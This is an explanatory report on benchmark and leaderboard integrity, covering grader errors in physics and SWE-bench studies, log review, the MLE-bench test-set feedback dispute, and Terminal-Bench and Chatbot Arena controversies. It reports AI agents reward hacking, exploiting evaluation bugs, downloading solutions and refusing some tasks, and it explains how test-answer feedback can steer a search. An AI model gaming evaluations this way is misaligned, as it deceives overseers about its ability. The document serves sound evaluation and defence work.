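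*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study, found many such false rejections in physics benchmarks. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks. For four of these, they reviewed only the questions on which the grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They attributed just 12 of these 250 failures to the model.

| Benchmark | Failed questions reviewed | Faulty question or answer key | Grader error | Model error |
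|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Many of the grader errors were simple. In one PHYBench problem, the model's answer for the tension in a rope was $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

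After the team removed the questions that the physicists had found faulty, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because only 116 of the original 202 questions remained. Nobody looked for wrong answers that the graders had accepted, and reviewing questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed could favor it over the other models.

The result from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the theory of materials, is stronger because physicists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it. After they repaired 29 questions and removed one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

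Using a language model as the grader removes some of these errors, but not errors in the answer key. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models received a false solution and marked a correct answer wrong because it didn't match. Giving the models correct solutions made them accept fewer wrong answers, but they rejected 12 right ones instead of 9.

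In March 2026, METR studied false acceptances by asking four maintainers of three software projects used in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code fixes (patches) by five AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into its project, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. METR concluded that they would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

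METR adjusted the models' merge rates to allow for inconsistency among the maintainers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a merge rate of 34% became 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores.

The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, which gives it a standard error of about 7 points. A baseline of 61% would raise the example's 50% to 56%, and a baseline of 75% would lower it to 45%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

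Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. Others worked but were badly written, and accepting those is a grader error only if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a patch is ready to merge. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

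Neither study concerns AI research tasks. The physics questions have definite final answers, and the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. The studies show that graders can err badly in either direction, but their error rates don't apply to a benchmark such as PaperBench.

A maintainer has to measure the grader's errors directly, by asking experts to mark a random sample of the results it accepted and another of those it rejected. With 100 results in each sample, an estimated error rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The experts shouldn't see the grader's decisions before marking the results.

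### Reading the logs

An agent can produce a correct final result by finding the answer instead of doing the research. The log shows which it did, because it records the instructions, every action the agent took and every response from the environment. The log should also include what the grader received and how it reached its decision.

Human reviewers can't read all the logs, since a single task can use 100 million tokens or more. Kirgis and colleagues recommend choosing a narrow question, such as whether the agent saw the answer, and reading example logs to turn that question into a precise rubric. A language model can then apply the rubric to all the logs. People check a sample of its decisions from logs that weren't used to write the rubric.

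Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this method on benchmarks that included CORE-Bench. Their rubrics covered access to answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and answers that were easy to guess. Each used the same scale:

- 0: no evidence of a fault
- 1: possible but inconclusive evidence
- 2: a clear fault that does not seem to affect the evaluation's validity
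- 3: a clear fault that affects whether agents pass

The automated reviewers, which Mohl and colleagues call scanners, found that some CORE-Bench answers were already in files the agent could open. They also found problems with a task in which the agent had to name the color of a line in a graph. The question failed on task validity because an agent could guess the answer without doing the work, and on outcome validity because the grader marked "light blue" wrong when the answer key had "blue".

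The scanners were much less reliable than people. GPT-5.4 caught about 70% of the cases in which human reviewers confirmed that an agent had access to answers, but its accuracy figures imply that only about 39% of its flags were right. For broken tools, it caught 74% of cases, but only about one flag in six was right. For unclear answer formats, it caught only a quarter of cases. Some false flags came from missing context. For example, CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software for the agent to install, and a scanner without this information will report a broken environment.

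Even these figures may overstate how well the scanners perform, because the human reviewers could see the scanners' output when assigning the final labels. The reviewers may also have missed faults that the scanners missed.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports better results for narrower questions. People confirmed 87% of 49 flags about whether agents had followed instructions on AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, and all 31 flags about whether agents had checked their work on CORE-Bench. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* measured only how many flags were right, because finding cases a scanner missed would mean reading many long logs.

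Reviewers can calculate how many logs they need to read. If a share $v$ of logs contains a fault and a reviewer notices a share $s$ of those faults, the chance of finding none in $n$ logs is

$$(1-sv)^n.$$

A person who notices 80% of faults would have to read about 75 logs and find no faults to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of logs contain one. A scanner that detects half of faults would have to check about 120. Both figures come from Mohl and colleagues, who assume the logs are independent. Three runs of the same 25 tasks don't count as 75 independent logs, because a faulty task will probably show the same fault each time. A maintainer who wants to find the faulty tasks, and not just estimate how common they are, should read at least one log from each task.

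Kirgis and colleagues used a targeted search to find faulty tasks in τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Language models then read the full logs and judged whether the grader should have accepted the result, without seeing the grader's decision. After checking by hand, the team found nine tasks that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight with ambiguous instructions and eight with database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

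Those averages imply that agents had passed the excluded tasks on all five attempts only 1.6% of the time, so the search had found faults that made agents fail. Faults that help agents pass would be more common among surprising successes, so a maintainer should search those as well. Nadgir and colleagues also found the faulty tasks and shortcuts in CORE-Bench by reviewing logs.

One objection to using a language model to judge logs is that it only adds a second grader that can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular action in a log is easier than completing the task. Mohl and colleagues' results support using scanners to decide which logs people read first, but the scanners raised so many false flags that a scanner shouldn't disqualify an agent by itself.

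### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

Some agents raise their scores by exploiting the grader or environment, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Kirgis and colleagues cite METR's paper on RE-Bench for agents that took shortcuts, and a June 2025 METR post for agents that interfered with the evaluation itself. After finding such runs, the maintainer still has to decide what score they should get.

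METR (2026) faced this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the evaluation environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

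| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measure of the model's ability. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

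The rule for counting cheating attempts can change which agent ranks first on a leaderboard. Suppose agent A makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 20 successes by cheating and 40 failures. Agent B never cheats, and has 45 successes and 55 failures. If cheating counts as failure, A scores 40% and loses to B's 45%. If the maintainer leaves out the cheating attempts, A scores 40 out of 80, or 50%, and wins. If cheating counts as success, A wins with 60%. A maintainer who chose the rule after seeing the results could choose the winner, even without meaning to, so the maintainer has to fix and publish the rule before any ranked agent runs.

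Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for the main ranking, because an agent then gains nothing from detected cheating. But this rule can understate ability, since A might have solved some of those 20 tasks honestly. If the maintainer caught every case of cheating, A's honest success rate would have been between 40% and 60%. A safety team should see both numbers, because the lower one alone could make a capable system look harmless.

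Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that agents cheat on a representative selection of tasks. In METR's test, leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limit. Rerunning only the cheating attempts would also be unfair, because the agent would get a second chance that it doesn't get after an honest failure.

The published rule needs to define cheating, and the agent's instructions should state the same limits. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so every agent should receive the same wording. The rule should also name who makes the final decision and give the developer a way to appeal.

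Some cases will remain unclear. In one CVE-Bench run, an agent used a secret key that it had apparently memorized during training. The human reviewer in Mohl and colleagues' study could not decide whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge. The maintainer could require two reviewers to agree before a run counts as cheating, and publish the number of runs they disagreed about alongside the score.

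## Running the leaderboard

A rule about cheating has little effect unless the maintainer can find out what an agent did. On many leaderboards, the developer runs the agent and the maintainer sees only the results. MLE-bench's leaderboard works this way, and in early 2026 its users argued publicly about which scores could be compared.

### From 17% to 64%

OpenAI keeps the MLE-bench leaderboard on GitHub. To enter, a team runs its agent on all 75 competitions, preferably at least three times, and scores the predictions itself with the benchmark's grading program. It then opens a pull request with its grading reports attached. If OpenAI accepts the request, the leaderboard shows the agent's average medal rate with one standard error.

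The first leader was the system with which Chan and colleagues launched the benchmark in October 2024, o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, at about 17%. By February 2026 the record on the main board was 64.4%. These are some of the entries that held it:

| Date | Agent | Main model | Medal rate | Hours | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1% | 24 | 1 A10 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6% | 24 | 1 H200 |
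| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | 12 | 1 A800 |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4% | 24 | 1 H100 |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | 24 | 2 RTX 4090 |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 24 | 1 H100 |
| February 2026 | MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% | 24 | 2 H100 |
| February 2026 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 24 | 1 A800 |

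Disarray, another entry from February 2026, scored 77.8% using a mixture of models. OpenAI later moved it to a separate table, and its reasons for doing so became the main issue in the dispute.

Models improved a great deal over these sixteen months, so much of the rise is probably real. But the entries also ran under different conditions. OpenAI asks teams to report any departure from the standard 24 hours and one A10 GPU, but it doesn't enforce either. PiEvolve's two entries used the same model and GPU, but the 12-hour entry won medals in 52.0% of competitions and the 24-hour entry in 61.3%.

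Hardware matters more than it used to. In 2024 a second GPU made no clear difference to GPT-4o's score. *ScienceFlow* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.2% for an agent that could use up to two GPUs, and estimates that it would have scored 63.6% with one. The estimate is based on records of how many GPUs each task used. It may overstate the loss, because on some tasks where the agent won a medal using two GPUs, it might also have done so with one.

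Teams also gave their agents different amounts of outside knowledge. Some agents search the web for strong models during the run, and others start with a prepared library of recommendations. MLE-bench's original instructions forbid agents from looking at other people's solutions, but the leaderboard has no column for what an agent looked up.

### How a local grader can guide the search

MLE-bench's test sets come from public training data, so every team has the test answers on its own machine. A team's scaffold can therefore run the grading program on each candidate submission and pass the score back to the agent.

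One way to use that score is to treat it as the candidate's fitness in an evolutionary search, where the scaffold keeps the fittest candidates and asks the model to modify them. Code that one team published for this purpose computed

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}} + b,$$

where $s$ is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and $b$ is 0 for no medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1. Any candidate with a medal therefore beats every candidate without one, and the search heads straight for the quantity that the leaderboard reports.

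A scaffold can also use the grader just to decide when to stop. Suppose an agent builds five candidates that look equally good on its own validation data, and exactly one would win a medal. Submitting one at random wins a medal 20% of the time, but an agent that checks each against the test answers and stops at the first medal always wins. If the leaderboard counts medals, the grader only has to return yes or no for this to work. The full score helps further by guiding the next candidates.

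*AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using test scores throughout the search, rather than only for the final choice, could raise them further.

The extra medals don't necessarily come from overfitting. With thousands of test examples, the candidate with the best test score usually is one of the best models. But someone with a new problem has no test answers, so they couldn't have identified that model. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) hypothesize that repeated use of held-out data has caused so little overfitting in practice because successful strategies are highly compressible. They let one agent search with a validation set, then test whether a fresh agent can match its performance from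 an extremely short prompt.

A short prompt limits overfitting because there are few short prompts. If $B$ bits are enough to specify the strategy, there are at most $2^B$ strategies to choose from. With $n$ examples, the gap between measured and true accuracy is then, with 95% confidence, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

for all of them at once, provided the fresh agent hasn't seen the examples. For 100 bits, or about six tokens, and 10,000 examples, this comes to 6 points. So an agent that received test-set feedback may have a fairly accurate score and still have an unfair advantage over agents that had to choose without it.

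Test feedback can also reach an agent through its developers. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) reports results on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions, and discloses that the developers could see test grades between rounds of development and that these grades influenced later engineering. Its headline figure counts the best medal ever recorded for each competition, which the paper warns is not an estimate of what a fixed agent would achieve in one attempt. Another developer could follow the same procedure, report only the final runs and truthfully claim that the agent never saw a test score.

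### The complaint about MLE-bench

The argument began in February, when hundredwz (2026), in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, submitted a score of 62.7% for the open-source agent LoongFlow. AtrixTang, a GitHub user, read the code and objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate against the test answers and used the score to steer its search. In AtrixTang's view, such a result measures "search efficiency over a leaked answer key". AtrixTang added that LoongFlow's team had acknowledged the practice earlier. The team did not respond to the objection in that discussion.

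AtrixTang proposed a separate "Oracle / Skyline" track for such entries. Another user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could tell whether teams with unpublished code were doing the same, and asked for disclosure on the leaderboard instead. Joe Needham of OpenAI replied that source code and full details of the method were not mandatory, although the leaderboard showed which entries had published code. He accepted the entry on 20 February.

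OpenAI then added a column for known leakage and ticked it for LoongFlow and for Disarray, whose team had itself reported using test-set feedback. It later moved both entries to a table of additional submissions.

That spring another user filed a long complaint about the decision as issue 138 in MLE-bench's GitHub repository. The user had checked the code and papers behind all 28 entries left on the main board. Only 15 had published a complete implementation, 8 had published part of their code or results, and 5 had published neither code nor a technical report. OpenAI had separated out teams that disclosed test-set feedback but presumed that unverifiable entries followed the rules, so a team could protect its place by publishing less.

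The complaint also accused two teams on the main board of using test-set feedback:

- Famou-Agent had three entries, including the one in first place. According to the complainant, its public repository contained the fitness formula above and no way of scoring candidates on validation data. The team had said when it submitted that its agent used feedback only from a separate validation set. The complainant replied that the team had emptied the repository on 15 March 2026 and had published no code to support its statement.
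- Leeroo's agent, KAPSO, stopped its search as soon as the grader reported a medal. The team had said so openly in its paper, and OpenAI had left its 50.7% entry on the main board.

The evidence against KAPSO is strong, since the code and the team's own paper agree. The evidence against Famou-Agent is weaker, because the evaluator the complainant quoted was in a folder of examples and dealt with a single competition. The team may have used different code for its submitted runs. Logs of those runs, or a rerun by OpenAI, could have settled the question.

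The complainant's table of findings can also be used to sort the 28 entries into four groups by how well an outsider could check them for test-set feedback. The complaint doesn't make this comparison.

| Complainant's finding on test-set feedback | Entries | Highest medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, according to the code | 15 | 61.3% (MLEvolve) |
| None, according to a paper or report only | 6 | 62.7% (MARS+) |
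| Nothing available to check | 3 | 63.1% (AIBuildAI) |
| Some, according to the code | 4 | 64.4% (Famou-Agent 2.0) |

The top score in each row rises as the evidence gets worse, but only by three points from the first row to the last. Four entries can fall into that order by chance, and they also differ in hardware and time. More seriously for readers of the leaderboard, only two of the ten highest entries, MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0, are in the first row, where the evidence is best.

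The complainant wanted OpenAI to restore a single board and add columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. They argued, in part, that nobody had shown test-set feedback to matter more than a sevenfold difference in computing power. That figure seems too low. The complainant rated an H100 at 3.4 times an A100, which would make two H100s about seven times as fast as one A100, but some entries used the older, slower V100. Feedback matters too, however. Its effect in the experiments by Toledo and colleagues was 9 to 13 points, at least as much as PiEvolve gained from 12 extra hours.

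Extra hardware also differs in kind from access to test answers, because someone working on a new problem can rent a second GPU but can't look up the answers. A result from expensive hardware therefore belongs on the main board with a label, while a result that depended on test answers belongs elsewhere. OpenAI was right to separate the entries, but it should not have relied on voluntary disclosure to do so.

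### The pause in submissions

OpenAI seems to have stopped accepting entries soon afterwards. On 14 May, warlockee (2026) wrote in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* that submissions were paused, citing a note dated 24 April, and offered to wait for a new process. BenMyoung's earlier pull request for another agent, *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, also remained open.

The leaderboard that Zhao and colleagues copied on 12 August had the same 28 entries as the complaint. This is consistent with submissions still being paused but doesn't prove it, and there is no clear sign that they have reopened.

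Warlockee states in the pull request that the scaffold does not show the agent any signal from the held-out test set "during rollouts" (the agent's runs). This is better than saying nothing, but it would still allow developers to study the test scores between runs, as happened in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search*.

Meanwhile, teams kept publishing scores with no maintainer to check them. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a medal rate of 70.7% in 24 hours, equal to the best earlier figure they had found, and 76.0% in 48 hours, which they call the highest reported on the complete benchmark. That claim holds only if Disarray's 77.8% is excluded. Like the official board, they leave out entries that used test-set feedback.

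Their two figures each come from a single run, one winning 57 medals and the other 53. Zhao and colleagues' three runs under identical conditions won 54, 53 and 51, which suggests that luck could account for much of a four-medal gap. Chen and colleagues warn that their table of published systems is not a controlled comparison. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its scores with the public leaderboard at all, because the entries there followed different conventions.

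### What each remedy costs and prevents

| Remedy | Main cost | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure columns | A few minutes per entry | Readers mistaking a 48-hour result for a 24-hour one | False or missing answers |
| Separate boards | A ruling on each entry, and appeals | Declared test-set feedback winning the main ranking | Undeclared feedback |
| Mandatory code and logs | Reviewers' time, and the loss of teams that keep their code secret | Feedback or copied answers that leave a trace | Runs that the team never reported |
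| Reruns by the maintainer | Up to 5,400 GPU-hours per MLE-bench entry, plus model fees | Hidden feedback, extra time or hardware, and lucky runs | Answers stored in the agent, and earlier tuning on the same tasks |

Columns and separate boards both depend on honest answers, and OpenAI's rule for MLE-bench gave teams a reason not to answer. A maintainer can remove most of that reason by adding an "unverified" status alongside "checked and free of feedback" and "known to have used feedback". Only entries checked and found free of feedback could take first place. A team that published nothing would then lose its rank just as a team that admitted to using feedback would.

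Code alone can be misleading, as the argument over Famou-Agent showed, because the published version may not be the one that ran. Logs are more direct evidence of what happened in a run. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, where agents could find later fixes in a project's version history. After this loophole was discovered, outsiders could use the leaderboard's public logs to work out how far it had affected earlier results. For private tasks, NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset.

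Terminal-Bench's maintainers began requiring logs after several incidents. Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that OpenBlock Labs had changed the time limits for its agent, OB-1. The maintainers believed the company had acted in good faith. They replaced its score with a footnote until it resubmitted, and wrote a checklist for approving entries.

The later cases were worse. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, OB-1 also contained encrypted solutions. The maintainers removed it, and the company behind it then apologised publicly. Another company, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, Pilot. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and the maintainers removed the entry but invited the company to resubmit. In several runs, a third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded a solution from the internet into its own instructions, and the maintainers changed those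 scores to zero.

Teams entering Terminal-Bench 2.0 must now supply logs for every successful run. An AI judge looks for reward hacking. Runs with reward hacking score zero, but teams can challenge the judge's findings. The maintainers promised to publish the judge so that teams could check their entries before submitting them. If a team altered the benchmark or gave its agent task-specific information, the maintainers remove the whole entry. This distinction is useful because an agent can find a shortcut without its developer's knowledge, whereas a developer who packs encrypted solutions into an agent does so deliberately.

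Asking only for the logs of successful runs saves storage, but the maintainer then can't see how often the agent tried to cheat and failed, or which runs crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. The maintainer of a research benchmark with 225 runs per entry, instead of thousands, can reasonably ask for all the logs.

Reruns give the strongest evidence. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team ran nine models on nine benchmarks itself, making 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. An MLE-bench run that takes a day on a GPU costs far more, so the benchmark's maintainer has to choose which entries to rerun.

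Thirteen entries set a new record on the main board between May 2025 and February 2026. Rerunning only those entries, with three attempts at each competition, would have checked the claims people were most likely to repeat. It would have taken 70,200 GPU-hours, or about $70,000 before model fees at the assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour.

For such a rerun, the maintainer would keep the test answers on a machine the scaffold couldn't reach. If feedback had been adding 9 to 13 points, the agent would lose 7 to 10 medals per run, well above the three-medal spread in Zhao and colleagues' runs. A smaller check on 22 random competitions might miss the problem, because the expected loss would be only two or three medals.

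The maintainer could also make test-set feedback less tempting. Agents sometimes misreport their own validation scores, through bugs or gaming, which is one reason the test score is so useful in a search. Chen and colleagues put the validation answers on a separate grading service, which the agent can query without seeing the answers. If the benchmark supplied such a service, every agent would have a trustworthy score to improve without using the test set.

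### Private testing before publication

Even accurate scores can mislead if a developer chooses which ones the public sees. The best-known case is that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chat models on which visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. It also reports that Meta tested 27 versions privately in the period before it released Llama 4.

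If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors too high on average, because of the same selection effect that inflates the top score in any large ranking. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the votes and conversations collected and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. More data makes it easier to train a model for the kind of questions visitors ask.

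The operators of Chatbot Arena rejected the charge of unfairness. They said they invited every developer to submit models for testing, so a company that chose to submit fewer had no reason to complain. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that the public couldn't try.

The first reply addresses the complaint about access but not the inflated score. If every company could test 27 versions, all the published scores would be too high, and companies with less money would still test fewer. The second reply is a fair reason to withhold the names of unreleased models, but not the number of versions tested. A maintainer can remove the selection effect by discarding the private scores and retesting the chosen version.

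On MLE-bench, a team could complete ten runs and submit the best three. The amount of computing a full run needs discourages this, but the Lite version needs less than a third as much. The maintainer can require teams to register each official run before it starts and to report every one, including the failures.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A maintainer that runs every test itself still has to choose a scaffold. ARC Prize, which maintains the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tests models on private puzzles and marks the results as verified. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

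The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one came from a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. Both results are genuine, but the standard scaffold gives the fairer comparison between models, and ARC Prize treats that score as the like-for-like one. The higher score is closer to what a customer might get from OpenAI's own system.

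GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench depended heavily on the scaffold. A leaderboard for research agents should therefore rank models in one common scaffold and separately rank complete systems, each with the scaffold its developer prefers. Running both rankings costs about twice as much as running one. If the maintainer can afford only one, the choice depends on who uses the leaderboard. A safety team, for example, needs results from the developer's best scaffold.

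### A model entry form

Completing the form below would have answered most of the questions in the MLE-bench dispute. The example describes an invented agent. The leaderboard should show a blank field as "not disclosed", and an entry that leaves feedback or logs blank should count as unverified.

On MLE-bench Lite, AIBuildAI's score appears as 77.27 ± 0.00 because each of its three runs won 17 medals. This standard error over runs shows only how much the result would change if the agent repeated the same competitions, so a zero doesn't mean the score is exact. If the competitions stand for a wider class of similar problems, an agent that wins medals in about 61% of 75 competitions has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Submitters report both standard errors on the form.

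| Field | What the team enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Benchmark version and any task the team changed or left out | Version 1, all 75 competitions, no changes |
| Model | Exact name and date of every model, including those used for review or planning | Model M, release of 3 March; no others |
| Scaffold | Name, version and link to the code that ran | Scaffold S 2.1, public code |
| Hardware | GPUs, processor cores and memory available to each run | 1 A10, 36 cores, 440 GB |
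| Time | Limit for each competition and the average time used | 24 hours; 19 used |
| Cost | GPU-hours and model fees for the whole entry | 4,275 GPU-hours; $1,900 in fees |
| Seeds | Runs registered, completed and included in the score | 3 registered, 3 completed, 3 included |
| Interval | Standard error over runs, and over competitions | 61.3%, ± 0.8 over runs, ± 5.6 over competitions |
| Outside knowledge | Web access, stored solutions, and any library prepared with these tasks in mind | Software packages and public models only; no web search |
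| Feedback used | Any test score or medal result seen by the agent during a run, or by its developers between runs | None during runs; developers saw total scores from two earlier versions |
| Logs | Where the complete logs are, and who may read them | All 225 runs, open to the maintainer and outside reviewers |

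## Correcting errors and issuing new versions

A leaderboard entry has to state the benchmark's version because repairing a task changes what the score means. Scores from after the repair are more accurate, but nobody can fairly compare them with earlier ones. Leaving the fault in place would keep the scores comparable, but they would still be wrong.

### MLE-bench's postponed repairs

OpenAI has postponed fixing errors in MLE-bench to keep results comparable. In the benchmark's README, Chan and colleagues list problems with 11 of the 75 competitions and explain that fixes would invalidate the leaderboard, since teams have already submitted results. Teams must still include the faulty competitions in their scores.

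Four of the 11 competitions leak their test answers. In one of them, the agent predicts whether a request for a free pizza will succeed, and one field can contain the name of the person who gave the pizza. An agent that feeds every field into a standard model will probably exploit this without trying to cheat. Four more competitions have data problems, such as missing molecules or missing columns. In the other three, the top human score is so close to the median that a tiny improvement can decide a medal.

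Each competition is worth 1.3 percentage points, so the four leaks could raise a score by up to 5.3 points. That is more than the 4.9-point gap between two of the leading entries, MLEvolve (61.3%) and ML-Master 2.0 (56.4%). On the Lite version, which includes the pizza competition and four others from the list, each competition is worth 4.5 points.

OpenAI promised to release the fixes together in version 2, archive the current leaderboard and add a column showing each entry's version. In April 2026 the README still described version 2 as upcoming, and as of early October there is no clear sign of a release.

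OpenAI could limit the damage without running any agents. Because every entry comes with grading reports, it could recalculate all the medal rates on the 71 competitions without known leaks. An agent with medals in 46 of the 75 competitions, or 61.3%, would drop to 59.2% if it had won medals in all four leaking competitions and rise to 64.8% if it had won none there.

Repairing the four competitions so they could count again would take more work. Three attempts at each would use 288 GPU-hours per leaderboard entry, or 2,880 for ten entries. OpenAI also lacks the code for many of the agents, so it would need their developers' help.

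### Reuse, regrade or rerun

Software developers often use semantic versioning, which numbers releases with three figures, such as 2.1.3. The figure that changes shows how disruptive the update is. In *Continuous Benchmarks*, the Terminal-Bench team applies this system to benchmark tasks, based on how each change affects existing results.

| Change | Figure that rises | Examples | Existing results |
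|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Third | Corrected documentation, a software dependency fixed at its current version | Reuse them |
| Minor | Second | A grader that was too strict, a loophole closed in the grader | Grade the saved outputs again |
| Major | First | New instructions, data, tools or time limits; new tasks | Run the agents again |

The largest change to any task determines the benchmark's new version number, and each leaderboard covers one version. The team's software, Harbor, compares existing runs with the new version to identify which ones to repeat.

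Suppose a benchmark has 80 tasks, and 10 agents have each attempted every task five times, or 4,000 trials in total. The maintainer then makes minor changes to 10 tasks and major changes to 5. Each task has 50 trials, so the maintainer regrades the 500 trials affected by minor changes, reruns the 250 affected by major changes and reuses the other 3,250 results. If each trial took 24 GPU-hours, as on MLE-bench, the reruns would take 6,000 GPU-hours, compared with 96,000 for rerunning every trial.

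Maintainers can regrade a run only if they have kept what the agent produced. Terminal-Bench 3.0 runs the agent in one container and the grader in another. When a trial ends, the software saves the agent's files, which can include trained models, source code and mathematical proofs, and passes them to the grader. A table of predictions is enough to regrade an MLE-bench task, but for PaperBench the maintainer would have to save everything the grader reads.

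A change to the grading code can still require a rerun. If agents can query a validation service while they work, changing that service alters the feedback they receive, so the maintainer should treat the change as major. Closing a loophole is also less simple than the table suggests, because regrading removes the points an agent gained through the loophole but doesn't show whether the agent would have solved the task honestly without it.

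### From Terminal-Bench 3.0 to 4.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 tasks, and version 4.0 followed in August with 66. The Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks:

- two that every current model solved in all five attempts
- two that models refused to do
- two with public solutions
- two with unresolved problems of quality or compatibility

It also repaired 19 tasks, although Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* counts 20. Some had unclear instructions and others had unreliable graders.

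The team also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit and adjusted processors and memory. In Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, explains that agents had failed some tasks because the limits gave them too little time or computing power. He also checked whether the hardest tasks were possible and found that a few were not, although all of them had passed the team's release checks. In some, the grader didn't match the instructions, and in others the time limit was too short even for the work the reference solution assumed.

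New limits and a different set of tasks are major changes, so the new version is 4.0, not 3.1. The team admits that this may confuse people who expect a new first number to mean a sequel. The new limits also left few old results to reuse, so the update saved much less than the one in the 80-task example. A single entry can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 5's run on the new leaderboard used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $9,600 according to Snorkel AI's table.

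Removing a task changes the scores even if no agent is rerun. An agent that solved 25 of the 74 tasks, including the two that every model solved, would fall from 33.8% to 31.9% if the team removed only those two. Removing tasks that some models refused helps those models and takes credit away from any model that completed them. That makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure only ability, but a buyer may also want to know how often an agent refuses legitimate work.

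### Linking scores across versions

To compare results from two versions, the maintainer can run the same agents on both and work out how the scores correspond. Suppose two agents score 60 and 70 on version 1, and 52 and 61 on version 2. A straight line through these two pairs gives

$$v_1 = 60 + \frac{70-60}{61-52}\,(v_2-52).$$

A new agent that scores 66 on version 2 would therefore have scored about 75.6 on version 1.

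This estimate is uncertain because 66 lies above both linking agents' scores. If all five scores have independent standard errors of 2 points, the converted score has a standard error of 5.4 points. For a new agent halfway between the linking agents, at 56.5, the standard error would be 3.1.

The Terminal-Bench team has published scores for six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
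|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
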